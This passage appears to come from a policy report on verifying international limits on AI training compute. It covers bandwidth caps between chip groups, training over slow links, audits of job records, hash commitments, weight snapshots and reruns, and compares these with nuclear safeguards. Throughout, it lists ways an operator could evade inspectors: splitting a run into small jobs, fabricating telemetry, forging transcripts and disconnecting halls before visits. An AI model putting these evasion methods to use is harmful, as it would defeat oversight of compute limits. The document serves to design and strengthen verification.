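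Rules based on network speed have a similar weakness. Ansari writes that the 2023 US executive order also covered cloud companies' clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations a second and 100 Gb/s of networking. The example site has a peak of about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If its operator had split it into three clusters joined by 90 Gb/s links, each cluster would have fallen below the computing threshold, yet the clusters could still have exchanged 2 TB in about three minutes.

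A fast network shows that chips could train together but doesn't prove that they did. Meta used Prometheus both for pre-training, the main run on large amounts of data, and for later reinforcement learning. An operator that switches halls between training and serving customers has a legitimate reason to install fast links everywhere. A slower network doesn't rule out training either. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public machines whose links had seemed too slow.

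Network traffic would be better evidence of use. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only with cooperative cloud customers, and its accuracy fell when a run was spread over several providers. Inspectors would also need equipment that records the traffic, such as the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose, and they would have to trust that equipment between visits.

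### A limit that allows serving but not training

An operator could also make the network physically too slow for large training runs. During inference, little more than text must enter and leave a group of chips. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and four bytes are more than enough to identify one. A group that produced a million output tokens a second would need a link of only 32 megabits a second (Mb/s). Training needs much more bandwidth, as the table shows for a trillion-parameter model. The last column assumes that software compresses the adjustments a hundredfold.

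| Link between two groups | Time to send 2 TB of adjustments | Time after hundredfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 scale-out links of one rack (57.6 Tb/s) | 0.3 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| One fiber link (800 Gb/s) | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| A slow data-center link (10 Gb/s) | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Enough for a million tokens a second (32 Mb/s) | 6 days | 83 minutes |
| A very strict limit (1 Mb/s) | 185 days | 44 hours |

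The limit has to apply to small groups within a site, not to the whole site. If each of the 1,400 racks at the example site produced a million tokens a second, the site would need 45 Gb/s to serve customers. That link could send 2 TB to another data center in six minutes. Traffic to customers grows with the number of chips, but the traffic needed to keep two copies of a model identical depends only on the model's size. A large site therefore has a legitimate need for a link that is also fast enough for training with another site.

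Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and a limit of 1 Mb/s between groups. They estimate that 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 need at most about 85 kilobytes of tokens a second, or 0.7 Mb/s. Ordinary training needs 131 gigabytes a second, about 1.5 million times as much.

Scher and Thiergart set the limit far below the training figure because they expected developers to find ways to train with less communication. They assumed that groups could exchange adjustments 100 times less often and compress them a hundredfold, which would reduce 131 GB a second to about 13 megabytes a second. The 1 Mb/s limit is about 100 times lower still. They stress that these figures are illustrative and that a real limit would need input from AI developers.

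They also checked pipeline parallelism, in which each group holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. The gap is narrower here because each token becomes a long list of numbers inside the model. With 5,000 numbers per token, as in their example, the limit would let through 12.5 tokens a second. Even with hundredfold compression, the run would process tokens about 2,000 times more slowly than Llama's did.

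To enforce the limit, the operator would install network equipment with a physical switch between a slow and a fast setting, and inspectors would check the switch without needing access to the model or its code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years. However, loading a model the size of Llama through a 1 Mb/s link would take about 75 days, so they suggest allowing fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could also use these fast transfers to exchange adjustments. If the link opened only inward, the group could receive a new model but not send out its own adjustments.

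The limit also has to cover every other connection out of the group. Besides the scale-out ports, a server usually has a separate port for remote management, often running at 1 Gb/s. At that speed, the management ports on a rack's 18 servers would give it 18,000 times the permitted bandwidth if inspectors overlooked them. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each group inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could be enough for training. A technician can swap a slow cable for a fast one in a minute, so the cabling would need cameras or seals between visits.

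### How far training over slow links has come

When Scher and Thiergart proposed their limit in 2024, the evidence for training over slow links came mainly from small models. They cite a test of a method called DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters, and a follow-up on one with 1.1 billion. With DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many batches, then sends the total change in its weights, instead of sending adjustments after every batch. The smaller model did about as well as one trained normally when groups exchanged results every 500 batches. The larger one did slightly worse than with normal training when groups exchanged results every 125 batches, and worse still when they did so every 500.

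Developers have since trained much larger models this way. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, 480 times as many as in that first test. Volunteers trained it over ordinary internet connections and could join or leave during the run. The software exchanged results infrequently and compressed them heavily, combining the two savings that Scher and Thiergart had multiplied. The model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in single data centers.

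In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided Google's chips into eight groups and cut each copy of the model into 24 pieces. The groups exchanged one piece after every batch, so exchanging the whole model took 24 batches. This method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and models with up to 9 billion parameters matched normally trained ones. In the longest test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for normal training.

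That run took roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP, counting about six operations per parameter for each token. This is some 3,000 times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it is weak evidence about the largest models. Still, a hundredfold reduction in bandwidth would make ordinary cables useful for training. If a trillion-parameter model had the same 6.2-second batches as Llama, normal training would need about 2.6 Tb/s between groups. The reduction would bring that down to 26 Gb/s, which one ordinary fiber link could carry, but which is still 26,000 times the proposed limit.

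Other features of the method would make an inspector's job harder. The program that combined the groups' results ran on ordinary processors, so a chip count would not reveal the machine that coordinates the run. Groups could also use different types of chips. In one test, the slowest groups trailed the fastest by 18 percent, and the researchers then added further differences in speed. The model still did about as well as when every group waited for the others.

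Groups can also leave a run and rejoin it. Douillard and colleagues tested this by raising the number of groups from 4 to as many as 16 for parts of a run, which cut training time by up to 38 percent without hurting the model. An operator could likewise disconnect a hall before an inspection and reconnect it afterward, while the rest of the run continued elsewhere.

Some developers have also tried pipeline parallelism over the internet. *Agora* (2026) describes a system used to train a model with 8 billion parameters this way. Participants exchanged results both between the layers of one copy of the model and between copies, and the system compressed both kinds of traffic. This matters for a limit on small groups because, with pipeline parallelism, no single group needs enough memory to hold the whole model.

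Other work reduces the amount of data further, with some loss of quality. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares methods on a small language model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. With two machines, normal training reached a perplexity of 34.1. DiLoCo sent 94 GB and reached 35.4 with an exchange every 128 batches, or 36.4 with an exchange every 512. A new method sent only 6.7 GB and reached 35.5. The differences are small, and with four machines DiLoCo at 128 batches did better than normal training.

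Measures like perplexity may also miss problems that appear later. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, point out that researchers have mostly compared how well the models predict text, and have done little to test how well they perform after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In newer work, Douillard and colleagues report that their method did not harm later training, and *Covenant-72B* describes a fine-tuned chat model that was competitive with similar-sized models trained in single data centers.

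### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, so the chips doing it mostly need to send out text. Only the chips that adjust the weights have to exchange large amounts of data.

Suppose the example site used each rack as a separate group. One rack could do about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 53 racks for a year. If generating answers took 98 percent of the computing, one rack could make all the adjustments while the other 52 produced text. At the speed Scher and Thiergart use for Llama, scaled up for faster chips, the 52 racks would produce about 10 Mb/s of tokens. This is ten times the limit on the receiving rack's link, but they think tokens can be compressed from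 17 bits to less than one, which would bring the traffic under the limit.

The other racks would also need updated weights to produce better answers. For a model the size of Llama, sending out the changes at 1 Mb/s would take about 18 hours, even after hundredfold compression, so the racks would always be working with weights most of a day old. The studies above mostly concern pre-training, so they don't show how much this delay would harm reinforcement learning. Developers could shorten the delay by using a smaller model.

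Synthetic data would avoid the delay altogether, because a finished model writes the training material for a new one and the racks producing the text never need updated weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that if most of the training computation moved to producing synthetic data, a bandwidth limit would not slow training much. An agreement could count this inference toward the training threshold, but inspectors would then have to know what the text was for.

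### Where to set the limit

Given the recent results, an ordinary slow link between groups no longer rules out joint training. At 10 Gb/s, it could carry compressed updates for a trillion-parameter model in 16 seconds. The 1 Mb/s limit is a stronger barrier. At that speed, groups training a model the size of Llama could exchange compressed updates only once every 18 hours, or about every 10,500 batches, while the longest interval in the studies above was 512 batches. Groups training a 72-billion-parameter model could exchange them about every three hours, or every 1,900 batches at the same pace, which is much closer to what researchers have already tried.

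The bandwidth limit restricts some newer model designs more. Wojdyla's model has 535 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them for each token, so its groups would have to exchange about 23 times as much data as groups training an ordinary model with the same amount of computing per token. An operator trying to evade the limit would probably choose a smaller model that uses all its parameters for each token.

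A 1 Mb/s limit may be too low for honest operators. Scher and Thiergart based it on Llama running on H100s, and a rack that produced a million tokens a second would need 32 Mb/s. Raising the limit to 32 Mb/s would put it only about three times below their estimate of the bandwidth needed to train a Llama-sized model, instead of 100 times. Compressing the tokens to one bit each would cut the need to 1 Mb/s but take extra computing. Images and video also need far more bandwidth than text, so racks that produce them might need an exemption and closer monitoring.

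The size of the groups matters as much as the speed of the links. One rack at the example site, with no outside connection, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in about six months. A bandwidth limit cannot enforce a threshold that low unless the groups are much smaller, and smaller groups would make it harder to serve large models. A rack on its own would need about 53 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so limiting the links between racks makes more sense for a threshold that high.

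The operator also would not have to limit every rack. It could, for example, apply the limit to 1,000 racks that serve text and leave 400 with fast links for permitted training. Inspectors could then concentrate on the 400, but those racks could still finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks, and their cables would look the same whether or not the run was permitted.

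## Job records and workload logs

Cables show which racks could train together, but inspectors need records to find out what the racks did last month. Large data centers keep many such records for their own purposes. *How to Catch a GPU* separates methods that catch a forbidden job while it runs from audits that catch a false declaration afterwards. Reviewing records is an audit, so it may not expose a forbidden run until the run has finished.

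### What the operator's systems record

A job scheduler is the software that assigns chips to tasks. An engineer might request 2,000 accelerators for 24 hours. The scheduler finds free servers, starts the job, and releases the servers when the job ends. It normally keeps an entry for each job with the user's account, the start and end times, the servers it assigned, and whether the job finished or crashed. The entry shows which account had which chips and when, but not what the chips computed, and the user can give the job any name.

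Chip telemetry, the stream of readings from sensors and counters inside each chip, adds some detail. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs can supply once a second. They cover how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the server's CPU. None of them reveals weights or data. The example site would produce about 78 billion readings a day. At four bytes each, that is some 9 terabytes (TB) a month, which is cheap to store.

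Cloud companies usually charge by the chip-hour, so their bills record chip use, and customers hold copies that the operator can't quietly change. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), the data cloud companies already hold can probably show whether a customer's job was training or inference and how much computing it used. The paper treats the cloud company as a helper in checking its customers, but in an inspection the cloud company itself may be the suspect. A company that runs its own models on its own chips may also not send any bills.

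Storage logs list the files a job read and wrote, with their times and sizes. A big training run writes a checkpoint of several terabytes at regular intervals, while an inference service loads its model once and then writes comparatively little. Inspectors would therefore want an explanation if a job labeled as inference wrote 6 TB every hour.

### Reviewing a random month

Inspectors should pick the period after they arrive, by throwing dice for example, so that the operator can't prepare one tidy month. The agreement would have to oblige the operator to keep its records at least until the next visit. Suppose the dice select 30 days at the example site. The review could then go like this:

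1. The operator hands over the scheduler's records, with a code in place of each customer's name. A customer keeps the same code throughout.
2. Inspectors lay out each server's month as a timeline and look for gaps and impossible entries, such as a job on a server that was at the repairer's workshop that day.
3. They compare the timeline with the telemetry. Chips that the scheduler lists as idle should draw little power and have almost nothing in memory.
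4. They compare the monthly total with the electricity records.
5. For a random sample of jobs, they ask for the bills and storage logs.
6. They ask the operator to explain what is left over.

Many gaps in the records will have innocent explanations. Technicians test servers after a repair, schedulers crash, and engineers sometimes log in to a machine directly. The operator should be able to support each explanation with another record, such as a repair ticket.

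Software that classifies telemetry would add false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's program misclassified other work as training about 3 percent of the time. If half the chips at the example site were serving customers, the program could wrongly flag about 1,500 of them at any moment. Inspectors would do better to look for large groups of chips that the program flags together for hours.

Agreement between the scheduler's records and the telemetry is weaker evidence than it looks, because the operator controls both. Gargiulo and Kulp call operator control the main vulnerability of the chips' own counters. Unless the chips protect and sign their readings, a careful operator could fabricate a month of telemetry to match false job records.

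### Adding up the chip-hours

In compute accounting, inspectors compare the chip-hours available with the chip-hours that declared uses explain. The example site has 100,800 accelerators, which offer about 72.6 million chip-hours in 30 days. After the review, the account might look like this:

| Use over 30 days | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | 36.3 | 50% |
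| Permitted training | 21.8 | 30% |
| Idle | 9.4 | 13% |
| Failed or under maintenance | 1.5 | 2% |
| Unexplained | 3.6 | 5% |
| Total | 72.6 | 100% |

Earlier sections assumed that accelerators reach a third of their peak speed. For accounting, it is safer to assume that a cheating operator uses its chips more efficiently, so the figures here use 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each chip, or 40 percent of the peak. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs about 27.8 million chip-hours, or 11.5 days of the whole site's capacity. The unexplained 5 percent would not be enough for this run in one month, but an operator could complete it in nearly eight months if 5 percent went unexplained every month.

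The other rows are claims too. The "idle" chip-hours would be enough for the run in about three months, so inspectors need evidence that those chips really did nothing. An operator could also overstate how many chip-hours its declared jobs needed, and use the difference for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest working backward from the operations in the declared work:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × achievable utilization)

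Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, is difficult to estimate. Baker and colleagues cite values from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Suppose the permitted training in the table did 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 21.8 million chip-hours, with the chips at a third of their peak speed. If inspectors assumed that a competent operator would reach 40 percent, they would accept only 18.2 million of those chip-hours. The other 3.6 million would double the unexplained share at an honest site. At 50 percent, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training, the gap would be 7.3 million chip-hours, a tenth of the month's total.

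If inspectors assume low utilization, they leave operators room to cheat, but if they assume high utilization, they end up accusing operators who are only inefficient. Baker and colleagues propose basing the assumed rate on what similar clusters achieve in practice, and helping operators who fall short to reach it. That would mean giving a rival engineering advice, though they think the possible gains are limited.

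### One run, many small jobs

The arithmetic above only works if the operator describes the declared jobs truthfully. An operator could record an entire forbidden run under false descriptions and leave nothing unexplained.

The simplest way to hide a prohibited training run from job records is to split it into smaller jobs. A job on 1,000 accelerators for 24 hours performs about 8.6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A chain of about 1,157 such jobs, each starting from the weights the previous job saved, would complete the run. The scheduler's records could be accurate and still show only jobs far below the limit. The operator could also run the jobs under different customer accounts or spread them over several cloud companies.

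Accurate storage logs could reveal a training run split into a chain of jobs, since each job after the first would begin by reading a large file that an earlier job wrote. But many legitimate jobs also start this way, such as runs that resume from a checkpoint after a crash and fine-tuning jobs that load a finished model. The agreement would therefore need to count operations over a model's whole training history, however many jobs it spans. Inspectors would then have to know which weights each job started from, and an operator that can falsify its logs could also falsify this information.

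### Fingerprints that fix the records in time

Hash commitments stop an operator from rewriting its records undetected after it learns what inspectors want to see. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. The operator could send inspectors a fingerprint of each job's record on the day the job ends and keep the record itself. Months later, inspectors could ask for a particular record, compute its fingerprint and check that it matches the one they received.

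The operator should add a long random number to each record before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise an inspector could work out the content of a short record, such as "server 412, idle", by computing the fingerprints of likely entries and looking for a match. Each record can also include the previous record's fingerprint, which fixes the order of the records.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, use this method to let a customer audit a company that fine-tunes a model for it. They point out that sealing a record prevents later edits but does not make the record true. An operator can lodge fingerprints of false records from the first day, but it would have to invent the records before knowing which ones inspectors will open, and keep them consistent with the bills, repair logs and electricity meter.

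Other designs would not rely on the operator to write the records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could sign their own records of how much work they did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting a cluster's network traffic to show that the cluster ran no undeclared work, which requires equipment that stays on site between visits.

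### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that starts from the weights in a chip's memory. A large model's weights are spread over many chips, so each chip holds a piece, and the piece changes with every step of training. Such a piece is almost impossible to produce except by doing that particular training. The scheme works as follows:

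1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the piece of the weights in memory, and stores a fingerprint of it where only the firmware can write. The timing is random because an operator who knew it could swap in false weights.
2. The operator keeps a training transcript for every run. It consists of the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints.
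3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, check them for tampering, and read the stored fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the operator has to identify the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. In a facility both sides trust, a computer reruns a few segments of the transcript and checks that they lead where the transcript claims.

The transcripts have to cover small runs as well as large ones, because inspectors otherwise can't tell which kind a snapshot came from. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed, so that an operator could not split a long run into many jobs and report a later one as the start of a new run. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so its transcript would have to include that model's history.

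The number of chips to examine follows from the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and kept a snapshot of it. Call this chance q:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of operations a chip does in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips at the site. The first part of the formula is therefore the share of the chips that the run occupies. The second part is the chance that a chip which takes f snapshots a day has at least one after M days, the time between checks. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to examine s chips in each period:

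s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) × M / T

With monthly checks and one snapshot every ten days, an operator gains little by spreading a run over a longer period. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 30 days occupies 38 percent of the example site's chips, and inspectors need to examine six chips for a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If the operator spreads the run over nearly eight months, it occupies only 5 percent of the chips, but inspectors get more chances to find it, and examining seven chips a month gives the same chance of detection.

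These figures slightly understate the sampling needed. A snapshot from early in a run could also come from a smaller, permitted run, so Shavit promises detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors who want to catch a run at the limit can halve H, which raises the sample to about a dozen chips a month. Lower limits require many more chips. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to sample 60 chips a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 771 for a run of about 10²⁵, and nearly 3,000 for a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴.

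The scheme depends on firmware to take the snapshots. Shavit notes that many chips already sold lack the security features to enforce this, and that firmware has no simple way to find where a program keeps its weights. Rivals would also worry that a chip's maker had built in a way to switch the snapshots off. Without snapshots, inspectors can still check the transcripts the operator chooses to show them, but a forbidden run would have no transcript, so they would have to detect it from the chip-hours it used.

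### What it takes to rerun a sample

Re-execution means running a small part of a declared job again. For training, a computer loads a checkpoint, repeats the next steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. For inference, it gives the declared model a sample of the recorded questions and compares its answers with the recorded ones.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for counting chips. If 5 percent of the declared work is false, 59 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including some of it. Inspectors should sample by chip-hour, so that a job on 10,000 chips is more likely to be checked than an equally long job on ten.

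A 6.2-second training step on 10,000 accelerators uses about 17 chip-hours. A single trusted rack could repeat it in 14 minutes and finish 59 such checks in 14 hours. But the rack can start only from a saved checkpoint. If the operator saves one every 100 steps, reaching a randomly chosen step means repeating about 50 steps on average, and the 59 checks take a month. Saving every step would avoid this, but storage is already a burden when saving every 100 steps, which produces about 25,000 TB a month at 6 TB per checkpoint.

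Xia and colleagues tested whether inspectors could save time by focusing on training steps that look unusual. Their program ranks the sealed records by how sharply the model's error and weights changed, then samples the top of the list more heavily. In tests on 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the top of the list included 9 of 15 steps with a tampered learning rate (the setting that controls how far the weights move in each step), but only 1 of 15 steps in which the trainer had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with tampered learning rates, and lengthened it by 38 percent in a test with skipped updates. The researchers set the sample sizes knowing where the false steps were, which inspectors would not know. If the operator knows the ranking rule, plain random sampling seems safer.

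The trusted facility is a larger obstacle than the computing time. Shavit describes a cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The operator brings the data, and the cluster checks it against the lodged fingerprints and outputs only "passed" or "failed". Scher and Thiergart consider such shared infrastructure difficult to achieve.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to avoid the need for chips that both rivals trust. Three small clusters would stand inside the operator's building, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data and repeat the same work, and no result would leave unless they agreed. The fast chips that repeat the calculation would never receive the operator's claimed answer,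 so a corrupted chip couldn't copy it. A malicious cluster could still leak one bit of information by failing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

### Why an honest rerun can fail

Computers round numbers after nearly every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and a different GPU model may combine the parts in a different order. These differences grow over many training steps. If inspectors repeated a training run and required identical weights, they would wrongly flag honest operators, but accepting close matches leaves some room for tampering.

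Software can force a fixed order, but this may slow training. According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly train in a mode that gives identical results each time, although it can cut speed by up to 37.9 percent. The paper describes a schedule that makes one of the slow parts up to 1.28 times as fast.

Identical results on one type of chip are not enough if the trusted facility has another type. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get exactly the same bits. They published all the training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Their method slowed training somewhat, and a leading model is hundreds of times larger. *CertiSum* (2026) reports identical training on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, even with a different number of chips, and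 often faster than ordinary sixteen-bit training. It uses a four-bit number format, which an agreement could hardly force on every developer.

Inference has the same problem. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the same model and question could lead to different answers on different GPUs, or when the GPU handled a different number of questions at once. Its method made the results of one type of layer identical on three generations of Nvidia GPU, though a model has other parts as well. Cankaya proposes that the operator avoid calculations in which the order of the additions depends on which processor finishes first, and record what else affects the rounding, including the chip model, the software versions and how many questions the chip handled together. The trusted computers would then imitate the original order of operations.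 Only the number of questions changes from moment to moment, so the extra record is small. Cankaya's program for this is a proof of concept that nobody has optimized for speed.

A failed rerun can mean that the record is false, that it lacks a detail, or that a chip is faulty. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn how often each kind of innocent failure occurs. A missing record is easier to judge, because an operator that can't produce a file matching the fingerprint it submitted fails the check, whatever the cause.

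### Transcripts built to deceive

An operator may also write a false transcript that passes the rerun. Researchers have already broken proof of learning, an early method for checking training, by constructing false histories that passed its tests. Baker and colleagues describe several such tricks, including one in which the operator joins genuine pieces of different runs. Only the joins are false, so a random sample will probably miss them. Inspectors can check the whole transcript with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights between two checkpoints.

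Another trick is to use "training" code that doesn't train the model but overwrites its weights with finished ones hidden in the data. To prevent this, inspectors could require the code to have the usual structure of training, with separate parts for measuring the error, calculating the adjustments and applying them. The operator could also pad a job with calculations that it declares but never performs, which would free chip-hours for hidden work. Baker and colleagues consider padding harder to detect than any other way of overstating a job's computing.

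Some defenses rely on fixing the training data in advance. If the operator submits a fingerprint of its settings and data before training starts, it can't later invent data that leads to a given checkpoint. Inspectors can also require a random order for the data and test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data used just before it. But in reinforcement learning the model produces its training data as it goes, so the operator can't fix the data beforehand. Shavit saw no obvious solution in 2023, and Baker and colleagues offer only a possible one, checking how the model generated the data. This gap is serious because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning.

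None of these defenses has been proven to work. Shavit sees one advantage for inspectors in that they can keep some of their tests secret, while the operator has to commit to its transcript first. If the operator has to keep old records, inspectors can also recheck them when better tests appear.

Accelerators also do non-AI work, such as climate simulations, and methods for checking training don't apply to it. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could move such work to ordinary processors, or that inspectors could rerun parts of it from saved states, much as they would with training. Shavit would leave some chips unmonitored until someone finds a reliable way to tell the two kinds of work apart. If a tenth of the example site's chips were exempt in this way, they could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four months.

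## What a visit can establish about past and current training

If an operator falsified or destroyed its job records, inspectors would have to look for physical evidence. Nuclear inspectors can often find it because work with uranium leaves dust that they can analyze years later, but a finished training run leaves nothing comparable.

### Dust that outlasts a building

The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* describes how inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to a laboratory in Austria. The laboratory codes the samples so that the partner laboratories doing some of the analysis don't know where they came from. Analysts can detect nuclear material weighing less than a trillionth of a gram. They can learn from a single particle how far someone enriched the uranium (raised its share of the isotope that splits most easily), whether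 it has been in a reactor, and how long ago it was purified. They can date the purification because it removes the products of the uranium's radioactive decay, which then build up again at a known rate.

According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, environmental sampling at nuclear sites relies on the principle that every process releases a little material, however well sealed the equipment. The head of the IAEA's sample laboratory compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where a speck of dust remains however often someone cleans it. Inspectors first took such samples in Iraq in the 1990s, at a plant that bombing had destroyed.

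Some traces last a long time. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes Varamin, an undeclared plant where, in the agency's assessment, Iran processed uranium between 1999 and 2003. Workers demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but samples taken in August 2020 still contained particles of processed uranium. At another site, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had cleaned and leveled the ground so thoroughly that the agency saw no value in going back to take samples.

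Traces also need interpretation, and inspectors need access to collect them. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria then leveled the site. Samples taken in 2024 at three related locations contained uranium from human activity, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). After Syria's government fell, the new one gave inspectors unrestricted access in 2025. Excavation uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, and in September 2026 the IAEA reported that Syria had been building one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

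Dust is better evidence that someone handled uranium than of how much they handled. To estimate quantities, researchers look for lasting changes in the equipment, an approach called nuclear archaeology. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) explains that most such work on reactors has used samples of permanent parts, such as the graphite in the core. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar test for enrichment plants, using the plastic gaskets that seal the pipes. Radiation from uranium gas permanently breaks the plastic's long molecules, which changes how much heat the plastic releases when it recrystallizes.

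Connick and colleagues irradiated plastic samples with a particle beam and estimated that the test could detect the production of less than one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium. A single gasket would leave some doubt, because about 280 times as much reactor-grade uranium would cause the same damage, but a second gasket from another point in the plant could settle the question. They did not test gaskets from a working plant, but the principle is useful for comparison because the damage depends on both the amount and enrichment of the uranium that passed through.

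### Why a finished run leaves no dust

Training moves electric charge inside chips and doesn't release a material that settles on the floor. An accelerator's main memory loses its share of the weights when the power goes off or the next job overwrites them. Training doesn't change what the chip can do. Inference uses largely the same arithmetic as training, so no part of the chip is exposed only to training the way a gasket is exposed to uranium.

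Model weights are also easier to remove than nuclear material. In Syria, inspectors found about 73 metric tons of uranium metal at a site they had not known about. The finished weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 TB and fit on a pocket-sized drive. An operator can copy them to another country and delete the original. Shavit warns that once a forbidden run has produced a model, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer GPUs.

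### What may remain, and for how long

A run still leaves some traces, but most of them are records that the operator can change. The table lists the main ones.

| What may remain | How long it lasts | Who controls it | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in chip memory | Until the next job or loss of power | Operator | What the chip is working on now |
| Checkpoints and training data | Until someone deletes them, longer in backups | Operator | That training took place, and perhaps when |
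| Traffic counters in switches | Until a restart or reset | Operator | How much data the racks exchanged |
| Lifetime counters in drives and chips | As long as the part stays in use | Operator, within limits set by the maker's firmware | Hours of use, data written, memory errors |
| Wear | The life of the chip | Hard for anyone to undo | A rough idea of total use |
| Purchase and staffing records | Often years | Operator, with copies at suppliers and banks | Preparations for a run, with dates |
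| Staff memories | Years | The staff | Whether, when and roughly how much |
| The finished model | As long as one copy exists | Whoever has a copy | That someone trained it, but not where |

Checkpoints are the most direct evidence, because a sequence of them records how the weights changed during training. Missing checkpoints prove little, because honest operators also delete old ones to save space. A deleted file can survive for a while in a drive's free space, but many data-center drives encrypt everything they store and can make it unreadable in seconds by discarding the key. If the operator made backup tapes, those may last longer. File dates are weak evidence, since an administrator can change them.

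Switches usually count the data that passes through each port, and these counts could distinguish training from inference well. Suppose 140 racks at the example site spent four and a half months on a forbidden run, and each exchanged adjustments at the 131 gigabytes a second calculated earlier for a group training Llama 3.1. Each rack would send about 1.6 million TB during the run. A rack answering questions at a million tokens a second would send about 48 TB of text in the same time. Even if the operator cut its training traffic a hundredfold, each training rack would still send more than 300 times as much data as the inference rack.

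Some inference services also move large amounts of data between racks, which would make their traffic harder to distinguish from training. A bigger weakness is that restarting a switch normally resets its counters to zero, and technicians restart switches for ordinary updates. If a switch had restarted a few days before the visit, its counters would cover only those days. Permitted training would produce the same kind of traffic as prohibited training, so inspectors would have to subtract it using the operator's job records.

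Counters inside drives are harder to reset. A data-center drive normally records the total data written to it and the hours it has been on. A run that saved a 6 TB checkpoint every hour for four and a half months would write about 20,000 TB. Spread over 1,000 drives, that is 20 TB each, while a 15 TB drive built for one full overwrite a day over five years can take about 27,000 TB. Inspectors could not recognize the run from so little wear, but if they had recorded every counter at the previous visit, they might notice an unexplained 20,000 TB. The operator could avoid detection this way by saving less often or replacing the drives.

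Nvidia's data-center GPUs also keep a lifetime count of memory errors. The count tends to grow with use, but error rates differ so much between chips that inspectors could infer little from it about how heavily a particular chip has been used. Transistors slow slightly as they age, especially when they run hot, so a chip that was busy all year should slow more than one that sat idle. Inspectors who had measured the chip's speed at the baseline visit might detect the difference. At best they would get a rough idea of how much the chip had been used, but not whether that use was training or inference, because both age chips in much the same way.

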